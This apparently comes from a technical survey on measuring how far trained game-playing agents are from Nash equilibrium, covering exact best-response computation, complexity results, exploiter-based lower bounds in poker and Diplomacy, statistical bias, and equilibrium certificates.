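The backward pass does not work when the agent has imperfect recall. Suppose an agent chooses A or B twice but cannot remember its first choice when it makes the second. It earns 3 for choosing A both times, 2 for choosing B both times and 0 otherwise. The best second choice depends on the first, so the evaluator cannot settle the second before the first. Improving one choice at a time can also get stuck at B and B, because changing either choice alone lowers the payoff to 0. Koller and Megiddo (1992) showed in *The Complexity of Two-Person Zero-Sum Games in Extensive Form* that finding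 the best strategy under imperfect recall is NP-hard, even for one player facing only chance, so no polynomial-time method is known.

The rule that some best response is always pure can fail when a player forgets. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe an absent-minded driver who passes two identical exits and cannot tell which one is ahead. Taking the first exit earns 0, taking the second earns 4 and driving past both earns 1. The driver's two pure strategies, always exiting and never exiting, earn 0 and 1, but exiting with probability 1/3 each time earns 4/3 on average.

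The same problem can arise with a memoryless neural network that sees only its current observation, because searching for the best deviation among such networks is a problem of imperfect recall. The analysis is easier if the deviator can remember its past, and this cannot lower the measured gain because the deviator could always ignore its memory. Opponents without memory do not cause this problem, because once their strategies are fixed, they just use the same probabilities at more points in the game.

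Opponents with long memories cause a different problem, because the evaluator has to include their memory in the state. An opponent that reacts to the last ten rounds of a game with two players and two actions each can have 4¹⁰, or about a million, different memories. The best-response problem is still an ordinary Markov decision process if the deviator can work out what the opponent remembers.

If the opponent's memory includes private observations or random choices that the deviator can't see, the deviator has to infer them from the opponent's behaviour. It then faces a partially observed Markov decision process, in which the best action depends on a probability distribution over hidden states. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that solving such problems over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means they are among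 the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The fully observed version can be solved in polynomial time.

Economists studied a related question in infinitely repeated games, using finite automata as opponents. An automaton has a limited number of internal states; tit-for-tat, for example, needs two. Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, found that computing a best response takes polynomial time when the number of opponents is fixed but is NP-hard when it can grow. Twenty opponents with two states each can have 2²⁰ (about a million) joint states. Ben-Porath (1990) showed that a single opponent can be just as difficult if it randomly picks one of many automata before play begins. The deviator then has to work out which automaton it is facing, and the moves it makes to find out may affect its later payoffs.

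An exact best response may not be computable when opponents can be arbitrary computer programs. Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that some program for the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has no computable best response. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-Computable Strategies and Discounted Repeated Games*, proved the same for a large class of repeated games with discounting, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. A best response still exists in these discounted games, but no program can carry it out.

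These impossibility results concern exact best responses. With discounting, an evaluator can compute the deviation gain to within any chosen error by ignoring rewards far enough in the future, provided the opponent's program always returns a move. In practice, this often takes too much computation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, all the rewards after round T are worth at most $5\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$ today. With γ = 0.9, stopping after 44 rounds keeps the error below 0.5. Against a deterministic program, trying every sequence of moves would take 2⁴⁴, or about 18 trillion, runs. With γ = 0.99, the same precision needs 688 rounds and about 10²⁰⁷ runs.

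### The largest exact calculations

For years, two-player limit Texas hold'em was too large for exact evaluation. Johanson and colleagues reported that the game has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, which would take about ten years to visit at three billion states per second. Researchers compared poker programs in tournaments instead, without knowing how much each program could lose to a best response.

Johanson and colleagues avoided most of the computation by grouping states according to what both players could see. The conventional method walks through the game tree separately for each hand the deviator might hold and looks up the opponent's strategy each time. But the opponent cannot see the deviator's hand, so the opponent's action probabilities are the same in every case. Handling all of the deviator's hands together can replace up to 1,326 lookups with one. The researchers estimated that this made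 the calculation about 110 times faster.

The paper also sped up the calculation at the end of each game. Comparing every hand of one player with every hand of the other takes time proportional to the square of the number of hands. Sorting the hands by strength first avoids most of these comparisons and was 7.7 times faster. The paper suggests a similar shortcut could work in negotiation, where a player may have private information about many possible deals but its payoff depends only on the information about the deal reached. Treating equivalent card suits as the same and running parts of the tree in parallel reduced the time further.

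With these improvements, Johanson and colleagues evaluated more than three dozen strategies, using ten years of processor time. They found that programs based on more detailed simplifications of poker generally came closer to equilibrium, but that better worst-case performance did not always lead to better tournament results.

Until recently, exact exploitability results for trained neural networks mostly came from small games, often Leduc hold'em, a simplified poker game with 936 information states. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released software that calculates exact exploitability in five much larger games. One is Liar's Dice, in which players bid on the combined result of hidden dice. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. In the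 "abrupt" versions, a player who tries to use an occupied cell loses the turn.

| Game | States | Information states | Best-response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | 11 seconds |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 27 seconds |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 27 seconds |
| Dark Hex, 3 × 3 | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 47 seconds |
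| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3 × 3 | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 47 seconds |

These times were measured on a 24-core processor with 256 gigabytes of memory. OpenSpiel's own best-response code ran out of memory on all five games. According to Rudolph and colleagues, their software takes less than two minutes on commodity hardware, which was fast enough to measure exploitability across 7,000 training runs.

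Their program uses the sequence form, which is about 1,000 times more compact than the full trees in these games. The program first converts the two policies into vectors x and y, whose entries are the probabilities of each player's sequences of moves. The first player's expected payoff is then $x^\top A y$, where the matrix A contains the payoffs and the probabilities of chance events. Multiplying A by y gives the value of each of the first player's sequences against the second player's policy. One backward pass through the first player's information states then finds that player's best response, and the program does the same for the second player. The matrix is too large to store, so the program generates parts of it as needed.

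The time needed to compute an exact best response depends on a game's structure as well as its size. Liar's Dice has more information states than the non-abrupt version of Dark Hex but takes less than a quarter of the time. In Liar's Dice, all bids are public and the only random event is the initial roll, so the program can reuse more of its calculations.

All five games are two-player and zero-sum. In a two-player mixed-motive game, the evaluator would need a separate payoff matrix for each player and would also have to calculate both players' current payoffs, which cancel in the zero-sum formula. With more than two players, the evaluator must value each player's sequences by averaging over combinations of the other players' sequences. The backward pass stays the same, but this averaging can take much more computation.

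An evaluator of a neural network also has to find out what the network would do in situations that may never come up in ordinary play. Holeček and Lisý (2026) do this in *NashDreamer*, which trains agents partly inside a learned simulation of the game. For every information state of the real game, they replay the history of observations and actions through the network and record its action probabilities, excluding illegal moves. This gives a complete strategy for each player, and they calculate best responses to it over the full game tree, using the exact probabilities of all chance events. The evaluation doesn't use the learned simulation, so errors in the simulation can't distort the measured gap.

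Simultaneous moves become hidden sequential ones, as in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example. The result is exact up to the numerical precision of the network's outputs. Holeček and Lisý used this procedure for Leduc hold'em and a five-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, and they used Rudolph and colleagues' software for Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. They considered exact calculation intractable for 13-card Goofspiel and for Battleship on a 5-by-5 board, so they trained opponents to look for gains in those games instead.

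The procedure also requires a fixed strategy to evaluate. Holeček and Lisý point out that some agents use a description of their opponent that is initially random for new opponents. In their view, NashConv is not well defined for such an agent because there is no single joint policy to measure.

These methods are far from handling games with complex alliances, such as Diplomacy. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and choose their orders simultaneously. In the first turn, 22 units have about ten legal orders each, giving roughly 10²² combinations. The median turn in which units move has about 10⁴⁶. Multiplying the number of combinations at every turn of a recorded human game gives a rough estimate of the size of the game tree, and the median across 21,831 games is about 10⁸⁹⁷. This is probably too low, because players agreed to cancel some of the games before they finished.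 By comparison, the largest game in the table above has about 3 × 10¹⁰ states.

Averaging over the other players' orders is already a problem in Diplomacy's first turn. A country with three units has only about a thousand possible sets of orders, which a computer could easily list. But comparing them exactly would require averaging over about 10¹⁹ combinations of orders from the other six countries, and then accounting for the rest of the game.

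### Checking a profile and finding one

Checking whether a given profile is close to equilibrium takes polynomial time in the size of the payoff table. Finding such a profile appears to be much harder. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception, because linear programming can find an exact equilibrium in polynomial time.

For games in general, the relevant complexity class is PPAD, which Papadimitriou introduced in 1994. Its defining problem concerns a network of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and one out. The network is far too large to list, but a short program can find any point's neighbours. One given point has an arrow out but none in. The path from that point must end somewhere, so at least one other endpoint exists, and the task is to find one. Following the path always works but can take exponentially many steps.

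A problem belongs to PPAD if it can be translated efficiently into this task. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if every other problem in the class can be translated efficiently into it. A fast method for any PPAD-complete problem would therefore make every problem in PPAD fast to solve, but nobody knows of such a method. A Nash equilibrium, like the end of the path, always exists, so the only difficulty is finding it.

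The hardness results depend on the number of players and the precision required:

- **Three or more players:** Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, proved that finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete when ε is exponentially small. They needed some tolerance because exact equilibria with three players can involve irrational probabilities.
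- **Two players:** Chen, Deng and Teng (2009), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved that the problem is PPAD-complete even for two players. It remains so if ε shrinks only polynomially as the number of actions grows, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- **Many players and a constant ε:** Rubinstein (2015), in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium*, proved PPAD-completeness for some fixed ε. The result holds even if each player has two actions and interacts directly with at most three others.

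Finding an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium for a constant ε is easier with two players. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003) gave a method whose running time grows roughly like $n^{\log n}$ for n actions, which is faster than any polynomial but much slower than an exponential. Rubinstein (2016) showed that for some constant ε this is close to the best possible, assuming that PPAD-complete problems require exponential time.

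These are worst-case results, so many individual games may be easy. Still, finding an equilibrium can be much harder than checking one, even in very small games. Ganzfried reports that one exact method solved three-player Kuhn poker with four cards in 1.1 seconds but could not solve the five-card version in eight hours. The five-card game has only 780 endpoints (60 possible deals times 13 betting sequences), so a computer can check any proposed profile almost instantly.

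One approach starts with a strategy profile and reduces the gap directly. In Chicken, lowering both drivers' probability of swerving from 0.6 to 0.55 reduces NashConv from 0.24 to 0.11, and at 0.5 it reaches zero. Ganzfried's algorithm, projected exploitability descent, does this for larger games. Each iteration finds every player's best response and holds those responses fixed. It then calculates how small changes to the current strategies would affect the players' total gain from switching to those responses, takes a step that should reduce that gain, and moves to the nearest valid strategies.

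The gap can still have low points that are not equilibria, and the algorithm is not guaranteed to avoid them. In the six-card game, it improved steadily but remained behind two older methods, fictitious play and counterfactual regret minimization. In fictitious play, players repeatedly best respond to the others' average past behaviour. Counterfactual regret minimization adjusts each decision according to how much better the alternatives would have done. The best results came from running fictitious play for 1,000 iterations and then switching to the new algorithm, which brought both the largest gain and the total below 0.0001.

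Each iteration also requires an exact best response for every player, so the method has the same size limits as evaluation. Ganzfried notes that three-player Leduc hold'em is already too large to store explicitly in sequence form. Martin and Sandholm's ApproxED also reduces the gap directly, but it uses learned approximations of the best responses.

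## Estimating the gap with a trained exploiter

When a game is too large for an exact best response, an evaluator can search for a good response and measure what it earns. The agent this search produces is an exploiter, and the frozen agents it plays against are its victims. The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the strategy of every player except one.
2. Train a replacement for that player, or find one by search, with that player's own payoff as the objective.
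3. Play new games with the replacement, play new games with the original profile, and record the player's average payoff in each set.
4. Subtract the second average from the first to estimate the gain, then repeat the procedure for every other role.

The evaluator then combines the estimated gains in the same way as exact ones, by taking their maximum, sum or average. Each role needs its own exploiter, because the seller may be able to gain a lot by changing strategy even when the buyer can gain nothing. The objective in step 2 also matters in mixed-motive games, because an exploiter rewarded for lowering the victims' payoffs would measure their vulnerability, and the strategy that hurts them most may earn the exploiter very little.

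### Why a failed search proves little

Let b be whatever strategy the search returns for player i. The best response earns at least as much as b, so

$$u_i(b, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma) \;\le\; \max_t u_i(t, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma) = \delta_i(\sigma).$$

The exploiter's true expected gain is a lower bound on the deviation gain, no matter how the evaluator found the exploiter. If the exploiter does worse than the original strategy, the evaluator can replace the negative gain with zero, because the deviation gain is never negative. The sum of these bounds over all players is a lower bound on NashConv, and the largest is a lower bound on the Nash gap.

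An exploiter's true gain is a lower bound on the best deviation gain, so a gain of 0.3 proves that the profile is not an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε below 0.3. A gain of zero is uninformative because the best deviation gain is at least zero for every profile. In the earlier Chicken example, where both drivers swerve with probability 0.6, a search that settles on always swerving finds a gain of −0.08 and misses the gain of 0.12 from driving on.

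In a larger game, even a much longer search can miss a gain. Suppose a frozen negotiating agent leaves its counterpart with a payoff of 1 unless the counterpart gives one particular sequence of ten yes-or-no answers, which triggers a mistake and raises the payoff to 10. If the counterpart currently earns 1, its deviation gain is 9. An exploiter that begins by answering at random hits the sequence in one game out of 1,024 on average, and until then every game gives the same payoff, so training has nothing to learn from. The probability that it has never seen the mistake after 500 games is $(1023/1024)^{500}$, or about 61%. After 3,000 games it is about 5%. With twenty answers instead of ten, it would be 99.7% after 3,000 games.

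Most victims are probably easier to exploit than this, because partial progress usually earns the exploiter some reward. But a flat training curve looks the same whether the victim has no weakness or the exploiter has not found one.

The bound also requires the exploiter to be a strategy the player could use in the game. It may consult the victims' networks, because a best response takes the others' strategies as given, but it may not look at their hidden cards, or at the results of their random choices before it moves. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) keeps the true hidden state out of its exploiter's search for this reason. An exploiter that could see that state might earn more than any best response, so its gain would no longer be a lower bound.

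### Methods of search

Local best response is the simplest of the main methods. Lisý and Bowling introduced it in 2017 for poker programs that were too large for exact evaluation. At each decision, the exploiter uses the victim's known strategy to infer how likely the victim is to hold each possible hand. It then looks a short way ahead and values the resulting positions with a simple poker-specific heuristic. According to Timbers and colleagues, this method exploited a surprising number of winners of the Annual Computer Poker Competition.

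Local best response can choose poor actions because of its short search or its rule of thumb. Timbers and colleagues point out that it sometimes did worse when it could choose from more bet sizes, which can't happen with an exact best response.

Any standard single-agent reinforcement learning algorithm can train an exploiter against frozen victims, without relying on a rule of thumb. The exploiter can learn from the outcomes of play, so it doesn't need the victims' action probabilities. However, training takes a large number of games and can fail for reasons unrelated to the victims.

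Timbers and colleagues combine learning with search. Their exploiter adapts the method behind AlphaZero, a program that chooses moves with the help of a neural network and a search tree. A later paper calls the search component IS-MCTS-BR, short for information set Monte Carlo tree search with a best-response objective. At each decision it works as follows:

1. Use Bayes' rule and the victim's policy to calculate the probability of every hidden state that fits what the exploiter has observed.
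2. Draw one hidden state from this distribution and simulate a line of play from it, with the victim following its own policy.
3. When the simulation reaches a position not yet in the search tree, estimate its value with a neural network.
4. Add the result to the averages for the information states along the way, and repeat.
5. Choose an action according to how often the simulations tried it.

In the earlier Kuhn poker example, the second player holds the queen and faces a bet. The weights were 1/12 for the jack and 2/12 for the king, so the search would draw the jack as the opponent's card a third of the time and the king two thirds of the time. The search keeps one set of averages for both cases, so it can't choose to call against the jack and fold against the king. The outcomes of the searches and games then train the network, which guides later searches.

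In small two-player zero-sum games, the researchers could compare their exploiters' gains with the exact NashConv. Neural-network exploiters achieved 97% of it against a trained agent in Liar's Dice and 93% against one in Leduc hold'em. Against a uniformly random player in Leduc, they achieved only 86%. An exploiter that stored its values in a table instead of a network achieved over 99% against the same player, so the shortfall came from the network.

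They also compared the method with local best response in a simplified version of no-limit poker with about 44 trillion information states. The victims were so simple that the researchers could calculate their exact NashConv, shown here in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per game:

| Victim | Exact NashConv | Local best response | Learned search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
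| Always calls | 2.33 | 2.31 | 1.61 |
| Chooses at random | 8.80 | 5.69 | 8.71 |

Local best response did much better against the player that always calls, because its rule of thumb assumes that behaviour, while the learned search did much better against random play. An evaluator with the resources for both should probably run both and use the larger bound, with the correction for selection described below.

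A strong general player is a poor substitute for an exploiter trained against the victim. In Leduc poker, a near-equilibrium strategy beat the victim by 0.72 per game, while the learned exploiters won an average of 2.23.

The first step of IS-MCTS-BR is a serious obstacle in larger games with hidden information, because the exploiter has to list every hidden state consistent with its observations and calculate how likely the other players' past actions would have been in each. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) replaces this calculation with a learned generative model, in a method called Generative Best Response. The paper applies the method to general-sum games such as Deal or No Deal, where the hidden information is how much the other negotiator values each item.

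During training, the true state is available from the simulator, so each of the exploiter's decisions gives an example that pairs its observations with that state. The generative model learns from these examples to produce plausible hidden states from observations alone. At each round of search, the exploiter draws a state from the model instead of from the exact distribution. If the victims follow a mixture of strategies, it also uses Bayes' rule to infer which one they are probably using. The rest of the search resembles the earlier method, with the exploiter maximizing its own payoff.

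An inaccurate generative model weakens the exploiter but does not invalidate the bound, because the evaluator measures the gain by playing the finished exploiter in the real game, where the hidden states come from the rules and the players' actions. However, the measured gain may fall well below the true deviation gain.

### Exploiters in seven-player Diplomacy

In 2020, two groups used exploiters to test agents that play Diplomacy without messages, a version in which players can cooperate only through their moves. Each test put one exploiter against six copies of the victim. The seven scores in a game add up to 1, so identical agents average 1/7, or about 14.3%, across the seven countries. If the exploiter plays every country equally often, its average score minus 14.3% is a lower bound on the average deviation gain.

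Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) used Sampled Best Response in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*. On each turn, the exploiter draws a few sets of orders, called base profiles, from the six victims' policy. It also draws a list of candidate orders for itself. A value network estimates how good the position would be after each combination of candidate and base profile, and the exploiter plays the candidate with the highest average. It searches only one turn ahead, so its strength depends heavily on the candidates, the value network and the number of base profiles.

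The researchers compared two versions of the exploiter. The "few-shot" exploiter took its candidates from a network that imitates human players and its value network from a separate training run. The strongest exploiter they found also drew candidates from the victim's policy and used the victim's value network. The table shows results for networks from three training methods, with four base profiles in each case. IBR stands for iterated best response, and the FPPI methods approximate fictitious play.

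| Victim | Few-shot exploiter | Best exploiter found |
|---|---|---|
| IBR | 0.129 ± 0.012 | 0.341 ± 0.022 |
| FPPI-1 | 0.262 ± 0.016 | 0.364 ± 0.023 |
| FPPI-2 | 0.140 ± 0.014 | 0.411 ± 0.023 |

FPPI-2's measured exploitability nearly tripled when the exploiter had access to its networks, although FPPI-2 itself had not changed. FPPI-1 looked by far the most exploitable in the few-shot test, but FPPI-2 had the highest measured exploitability against the best exploiters. A smaller lower bound does not show that an agent is harder to exploit, since its true deviation gain could be anywhere above the bound.

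Anthony and colleagues do not state a unit for these figures. The figures cannot be raw scores, because some entries for weaker exploiters are negative and the paper defines exploitability as a margin over the victims. If they are the amount by which the average score exceeds 1/7, then 0.411 corresponds to a score of about 55%. But the paper gives the win rate of the strongest exploiters as 48%, so the scale is uncertain. The figures are safer to compare with each other than with results from other papers.

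Access to a victim's networks helps an exploiter only if those networks are accurate. One victim was a network that imitated human players. Its value network had learned from human games and misjudged positions that arose when the agents played. Using this value network produced weak exploits, so the researchers replaced it with one from their reinforcement learning runs.

In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained exploiters by reinforcement learning to test two agents. The "blueprint" was a neural network that imitated human play. SearchBot took the blueprint's most likely orders on each turn and searched for an approximate equilibrium among them.

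SearchBot needed at least a minute per turn even at its fastest settings, which made training an exploiter against it impractical. The researchers therefore recorded SearchBot playing against itself and trained a network to copy its moves. This clone needed only one network pass per turn. The exploiter scored at least 42% against six copies of the clone and at least 54% against six copies of the blueprint, so the average deviation gain is at least 0.28 for the clone and at least 0.40 for the blueprint.

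The 42% figure is not a bound for SearchBot, because the clone is weaker and follows a different strategy. The exploiter could learn to take advantage of errors that SearchBot would not make. Gray and colleagues think a similar exploiter would probably achieve at most 42% against SearchBot, though a stronger one might do better. An evaluator could obtain a valid lower bound by playing the finished exploiter against SearchBot itself, which would take far fewer games than training.

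The exploiters against the clone and the blueprint started as copies of their victims, so training began with a competent player and a gain of about zero. Starting this way may also keep the search close to the victim's habits. Training became unstable when the exploiter's choices were no longer random enough, and an extra reward for randomness was critical to fixing this. The researchers had to approximate that reward because the number of possible orders was huge. Without it, an exploiter's poor result could have been due more to the training method than to the victim being hard to exploit.

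Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, also looked for weaknesses by playing a combined 35 games against six copies of each agent. They averaged 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot. The humans lost to SearchBot on average, which is a good result for the agent, but such a test can miss a lot. The trained exploiter scored more than twice as much as the experts against the same blueprint playing with the same amount of randomness.

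BRBot, a much simpler exploiter, did even better, scoring 69.3% against six blueprint agents. It chose its best order for the current turn, assuming that everyone else was following the blueprint. The blueprint played less randomly in that test, so the result is not directly comparable with the other two. BRBot scored only 11.1% against SearchBot, but its assumption about the other players was wrong there.

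Gray and colleagues also measured the gap within the small game that SearchBot solves on each turn. More rounds of search brought the gap close to zero. That game includes only a limited set of orders for the current turn and assumes that everyone plays the blueprint afterwards. The small gap therefore shows that the search worked, but a player might still gain by choosing an order outside the set or by deviating over several turns.

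Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) trained an agent for a two-player variant of Diplomacy, France against Austria, as well as for the full game. The two-player variant is purely competitive, so an exploiter's gain there estimates the agent's worst-case loss, as it does in poker.

### Noise and the best of several exploiters

The lower-bound argument uses true expected payoffs, but an evaluator only sees averages over a limited number of games. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality the average of n independent games exceeds the true mean by more than t with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$, and the same bound applies to falling below it by more than t. With 1,000 games and t = 0.043, the bound is about 2.5% in each direction.

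The estimated gain contains two such errors, since the exploiter may have been lucky and the original strategy unlucky. With 1,000 games for each, the evaluator can subtract 2 × 0.043 = 0.086 from the measured gain to get a lower bound that holds with at least 95% probability. A measured gain of 0.05 would therefore not be enough to show any real gain. Reducing each margin to 0.01 would take about 18,400 games per estimate.

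Picking the exploiter with the highest measured win rate adds an upward bias. Suppose an evaluator trains ten exploiters, and each wins exactly half its games in the long run, as the original agent does. If each plays 100 games, its measured win rate has a standard error of 0.05. The highest of ten independent estimates is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so an evaluator who reports the best result will report an average gain of about 0.077 when the true gain is zero.

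More generally, if $\hat g_k$ is an unbiased estimate of the gain $g_k$ of exploiter k, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k \hat g_k\Big] \;\ge\; \max_k g_k.$$

The highest estimates are disproportionately those that noise has pushed up. The same bias arises when an evaluator picks the best checkpoint from a training run or the best of several random seeds. It also affects the Nash gap, since taking the largest of several noisy gains favours whichever player's estimate happens to be too high. Replacing negative estimates with zero also raises the average.

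The simplest remedy is to choose the exploiter on one set of games and score it on another. The new games played no part in the choice, so they give an unbiased estimate for the chosen exploiter. If running new games is impractical, the evaluator can widen the margin to allow for every exploiter tested. Suppose each exploiter plays 1,000 games and the evaluator accepts a 2.5% chance that any score is too high by more than the margin. The margin is then about 0.055 for ten exploiters, compared with 0.043 for one.

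For each network, Anthony and colleagues report the highest bound they found across sampling temperatures, which control how randomly the network plays. If they used the same games to choose the temperature and to measure the bound, the reported bounds are slightly too high. With margins of around 0.02, this bias is probably much smaller than the difference between the two exploiters.

### A recent finite-budget NashConv

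Adalat and colleagues used trained exploiters in 2026 to check agents in eight mixed-motive tasks, including Stag Hunt, Coins, Territory and Commons Harvest. For each agent, they froze the others and continued training that agent for a fixed extra budget, using the same learning algorithm. If $\sigma^{(i)}$ is the profile after this search for agent i, their approximate NashConv is

$$\text{NashConv}^{\approx}(\sigma) = \sum_i \max\big\{0,\; \hat u_i(\sigma^{(i)}) - \hat u_i(\sigma)\big\},$$

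where each $\hat u_i$ is the share of simulated episodes in which agent i completes its task. If the score exceeds their tolerance of 0.05, they train the original profile for up to 25% more steps and measure it again. They state that the limited search and sampling noise rule out a certificate that the profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

The searches were far shorter than the original training. The search column in the table gives the number of training iterations times the steps in each batch, assuming one batch per iteration.

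| Task | Approximate NashConv | Search steps per agent | Original training steps | Evaluation episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.000 | 2,048 | 500,224 | 50 |
| Territory | 0.031 | 1,536 | 200,192 | 32 |
| Coins | 0.044 | 1,536 | 200,192 | 32 |
| Commons Harvest | 0.206 | 1,536 | 200,192 | 32 |

A Commons Harvest episode can last 1,000 steps, so each search there covers only about one and a half full-length episodes. These searches still found the largest gains in the table, which suggests that longer searches might find more.

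With only 32 evaluation episodes, noise can also produce apparent gains. In Coins, each of the two agents succeeds about half the time, so its measured success rate has a standard error of about 0.09. If the estimates before and after the search are independent, their difference has a standard error of about 0.125. Even if neither search improved anything, replacing negative differences with zero would produce an average score of about 0.05 per agent, or 0.10 for the pair. The reported 0.044, an average over five training runs, is therefore not evidence of a real gain, but it also does not show that the gain is small.

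Adalat and colleagues choose which agent to report using one set of episodes, then estimate its success rate from 1,000 new episodes per training run. This avoids most of the selection bias in the reported rate.

The search missed a gain in another of their tasks, the two-player version of Pursuit Capture, where a guard succeeds by catching an intruder before the episode ends. The trained guard's measured success rate and the approximate NashConv were both 0.000. But the researchers calculated that an optimal guard would succeed about 13% of the time against the strongest possible intruder. They use this figure to show that the guard can't reach its required success rate of 30% in equilibrium. It also implies that the guard could gain about 0.13 against the trained intruder, since a strategy that succeeds 13% of the time against the strongest intruder does at least as well against any other.

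The true NashConv is therefore about 0.13 or more, well above the 0.05 threshold, provided the guard can use any strategy that the calculation allows. The search may have missed this gap because it starts with a guard that almost never catches the intruder, and the reward for a catch comes only at the end of the episode. A short search may never produce a catch to learn from, as with the hidden sequence of answers in the negotiation example.

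## Proving that the gap is small

To prove that a gap is at most 0.05, an evaluator has to rule out every deviation worth more than 0.05, including the ones nobody has tried. An exploiter can't rule these out, because it only shows what one deviation earns. The evaluator needs a fact that covers all untested deviations, such as a cap on the payoffs in an unexplored part of the game or a limit on how fast payoffs change between similar strategies.

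Many proofs that the gap is small overestimate what a player could earn by deviating, then subtract an underestimate of what it earns now. The difference is a valid upper bound on the gap as long as the first estimate is not too low and the second is not too high, but it can be far above the true gap.

### Certificates for partly explored games

*Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) applies this idea to a game tree that the evaluator has only partly explored. The evaluator stores the explored part, called the trunk, and a strategy profile for it. Wherever exploration stopped, the trunk has an endpoint with lower and upper bounds on each player's possible payoff from play below it. These bounds can come from the rules of the game. For example, if two agents are dividing goods worth 10, neither can get more than 10.

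Let $\alpha_i(\sigma)$ be player i's payoff in the profile if every unexplored branch pays it the lower bound. Let $\beta_i^*(\sigma_{-i})$ be its best-response payoff if every unexplored branch pays it the upper bound. Then

$$\delta_i(\sigma) \le \beta_i^*(\sigma_{-i}) - \alpha_i(\sigma).$$

If the right-hand side is at most ε for every player, the trunk and the profile form an ε-certificate. The full profile is then an ε-Nash equilibrium no matter what the players do in the unexplored branches.

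Suppose a seller can offer a buyer a standard contract or hold an auction. If it offers the contract, the buyer can sign or start a negotiation. The auction and the negotiation may each contain billions of positions, and the evaluator has explored neither:

| Outcome | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer signs the contract | 5 | 5 |
| Buyer negotiates (unexplored) | 0 to 6 | 0 to 4 |
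| Seller holds an auction (unexplored) | 0 to 5.5 | 0 to 8 |

If the seller always offers the contract and the buyer always signs, the buyer can't gain by negotiating, because negotiating gives the buyer at most 4. The seller might gain up to 0.5 by holding an auction, so this is a 0.5-certificate. If further exploration lowered the auction's upper bound for the seller to 5, the certificate would prove an exact equilibrium.

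The bound is weaker if the profile itself leads into unexplored branches. If the buyer negotiates 10% of the time, the seller's current payoff could be as low as 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and the bound on its gain rises from 0.5 to 1. Neural networks usually give every legal action some probability, so each unexplored branch adds to the bound in proportion to how often play could reach it.

Checking a certificate uses the same backward pass as computing an exact best response and takes time linear in the size of the trunk. The check works with any number of players and any payoffs.

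The trunk can leave out a branch without weakening the certificate if no player could reach that branch by deviating alone. Certificates can therefore be small when players use few of their available actions. In a two-player zero-sum game with alternating moves, no chance events and no hidden information, a tree with N endpoints has an exact certificate with roughly √N nodes. For example, a tree with ten choices at each of ten moves has 10 billion endpoints but an exact certificate of around 100,000 nodes.

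Some games with hidden information have no small certificate. Zhang and Sandholm's example is a repeated version of matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails and one wins if the choices match. After each round, the second player learns the first player's choice, but the first learns nothing. The first player has to keep choosing almost at random, because the second could exploit any pattern. The first player therefore uses nearly every possible sequence of choices, and the second player's deviations can lead almost anywhere in the game tree.

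Zhang and Sandholm prove that any ε-certificate for this game needs at least on the order of $N^{1-O(\varepsilon)}$ nodes. With ten rounds, the game has about a million endpoints. Leaving out the last round cuts the tree to a quarter of its size but leaves a tenth of the maximum score unaccounted for.

In their experiments, exact certificates covered between about 1% and 29% of the tree. Some of the larger games were:

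| Game | Nodes in the game | Certificate found | After removing unnecessary nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search game | 234,705 | 5.8% | 2.4% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 2,006,323 | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards, random prize order | 8,530,656 | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| Leduc hold'em, 13 ranks | 3,578,472 | 9.4% | 3.0% |

This version of Leduc allows unlimited raises, so the full game tree is infinite. The table counts only nodes with up to 12 raises in a row, and the algorithm never had to search beyond that limit to prove an exact equilibrium.

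All of these games are two-player and zero-sum. The algorithm chooses the strategies itself, exploring until it finds an equilibrium it can certify. An evaluator of a trained agent has to work with the agent's existing strategy, and Zhang and Sandholm list better methods for that case as future research. In mixed-motive games, checking a certificate is just as fast, but Zhang and Sandholm don't expect there to be an efficient way to find one, because finding an approximate equilibrium is already PPAD-complete.

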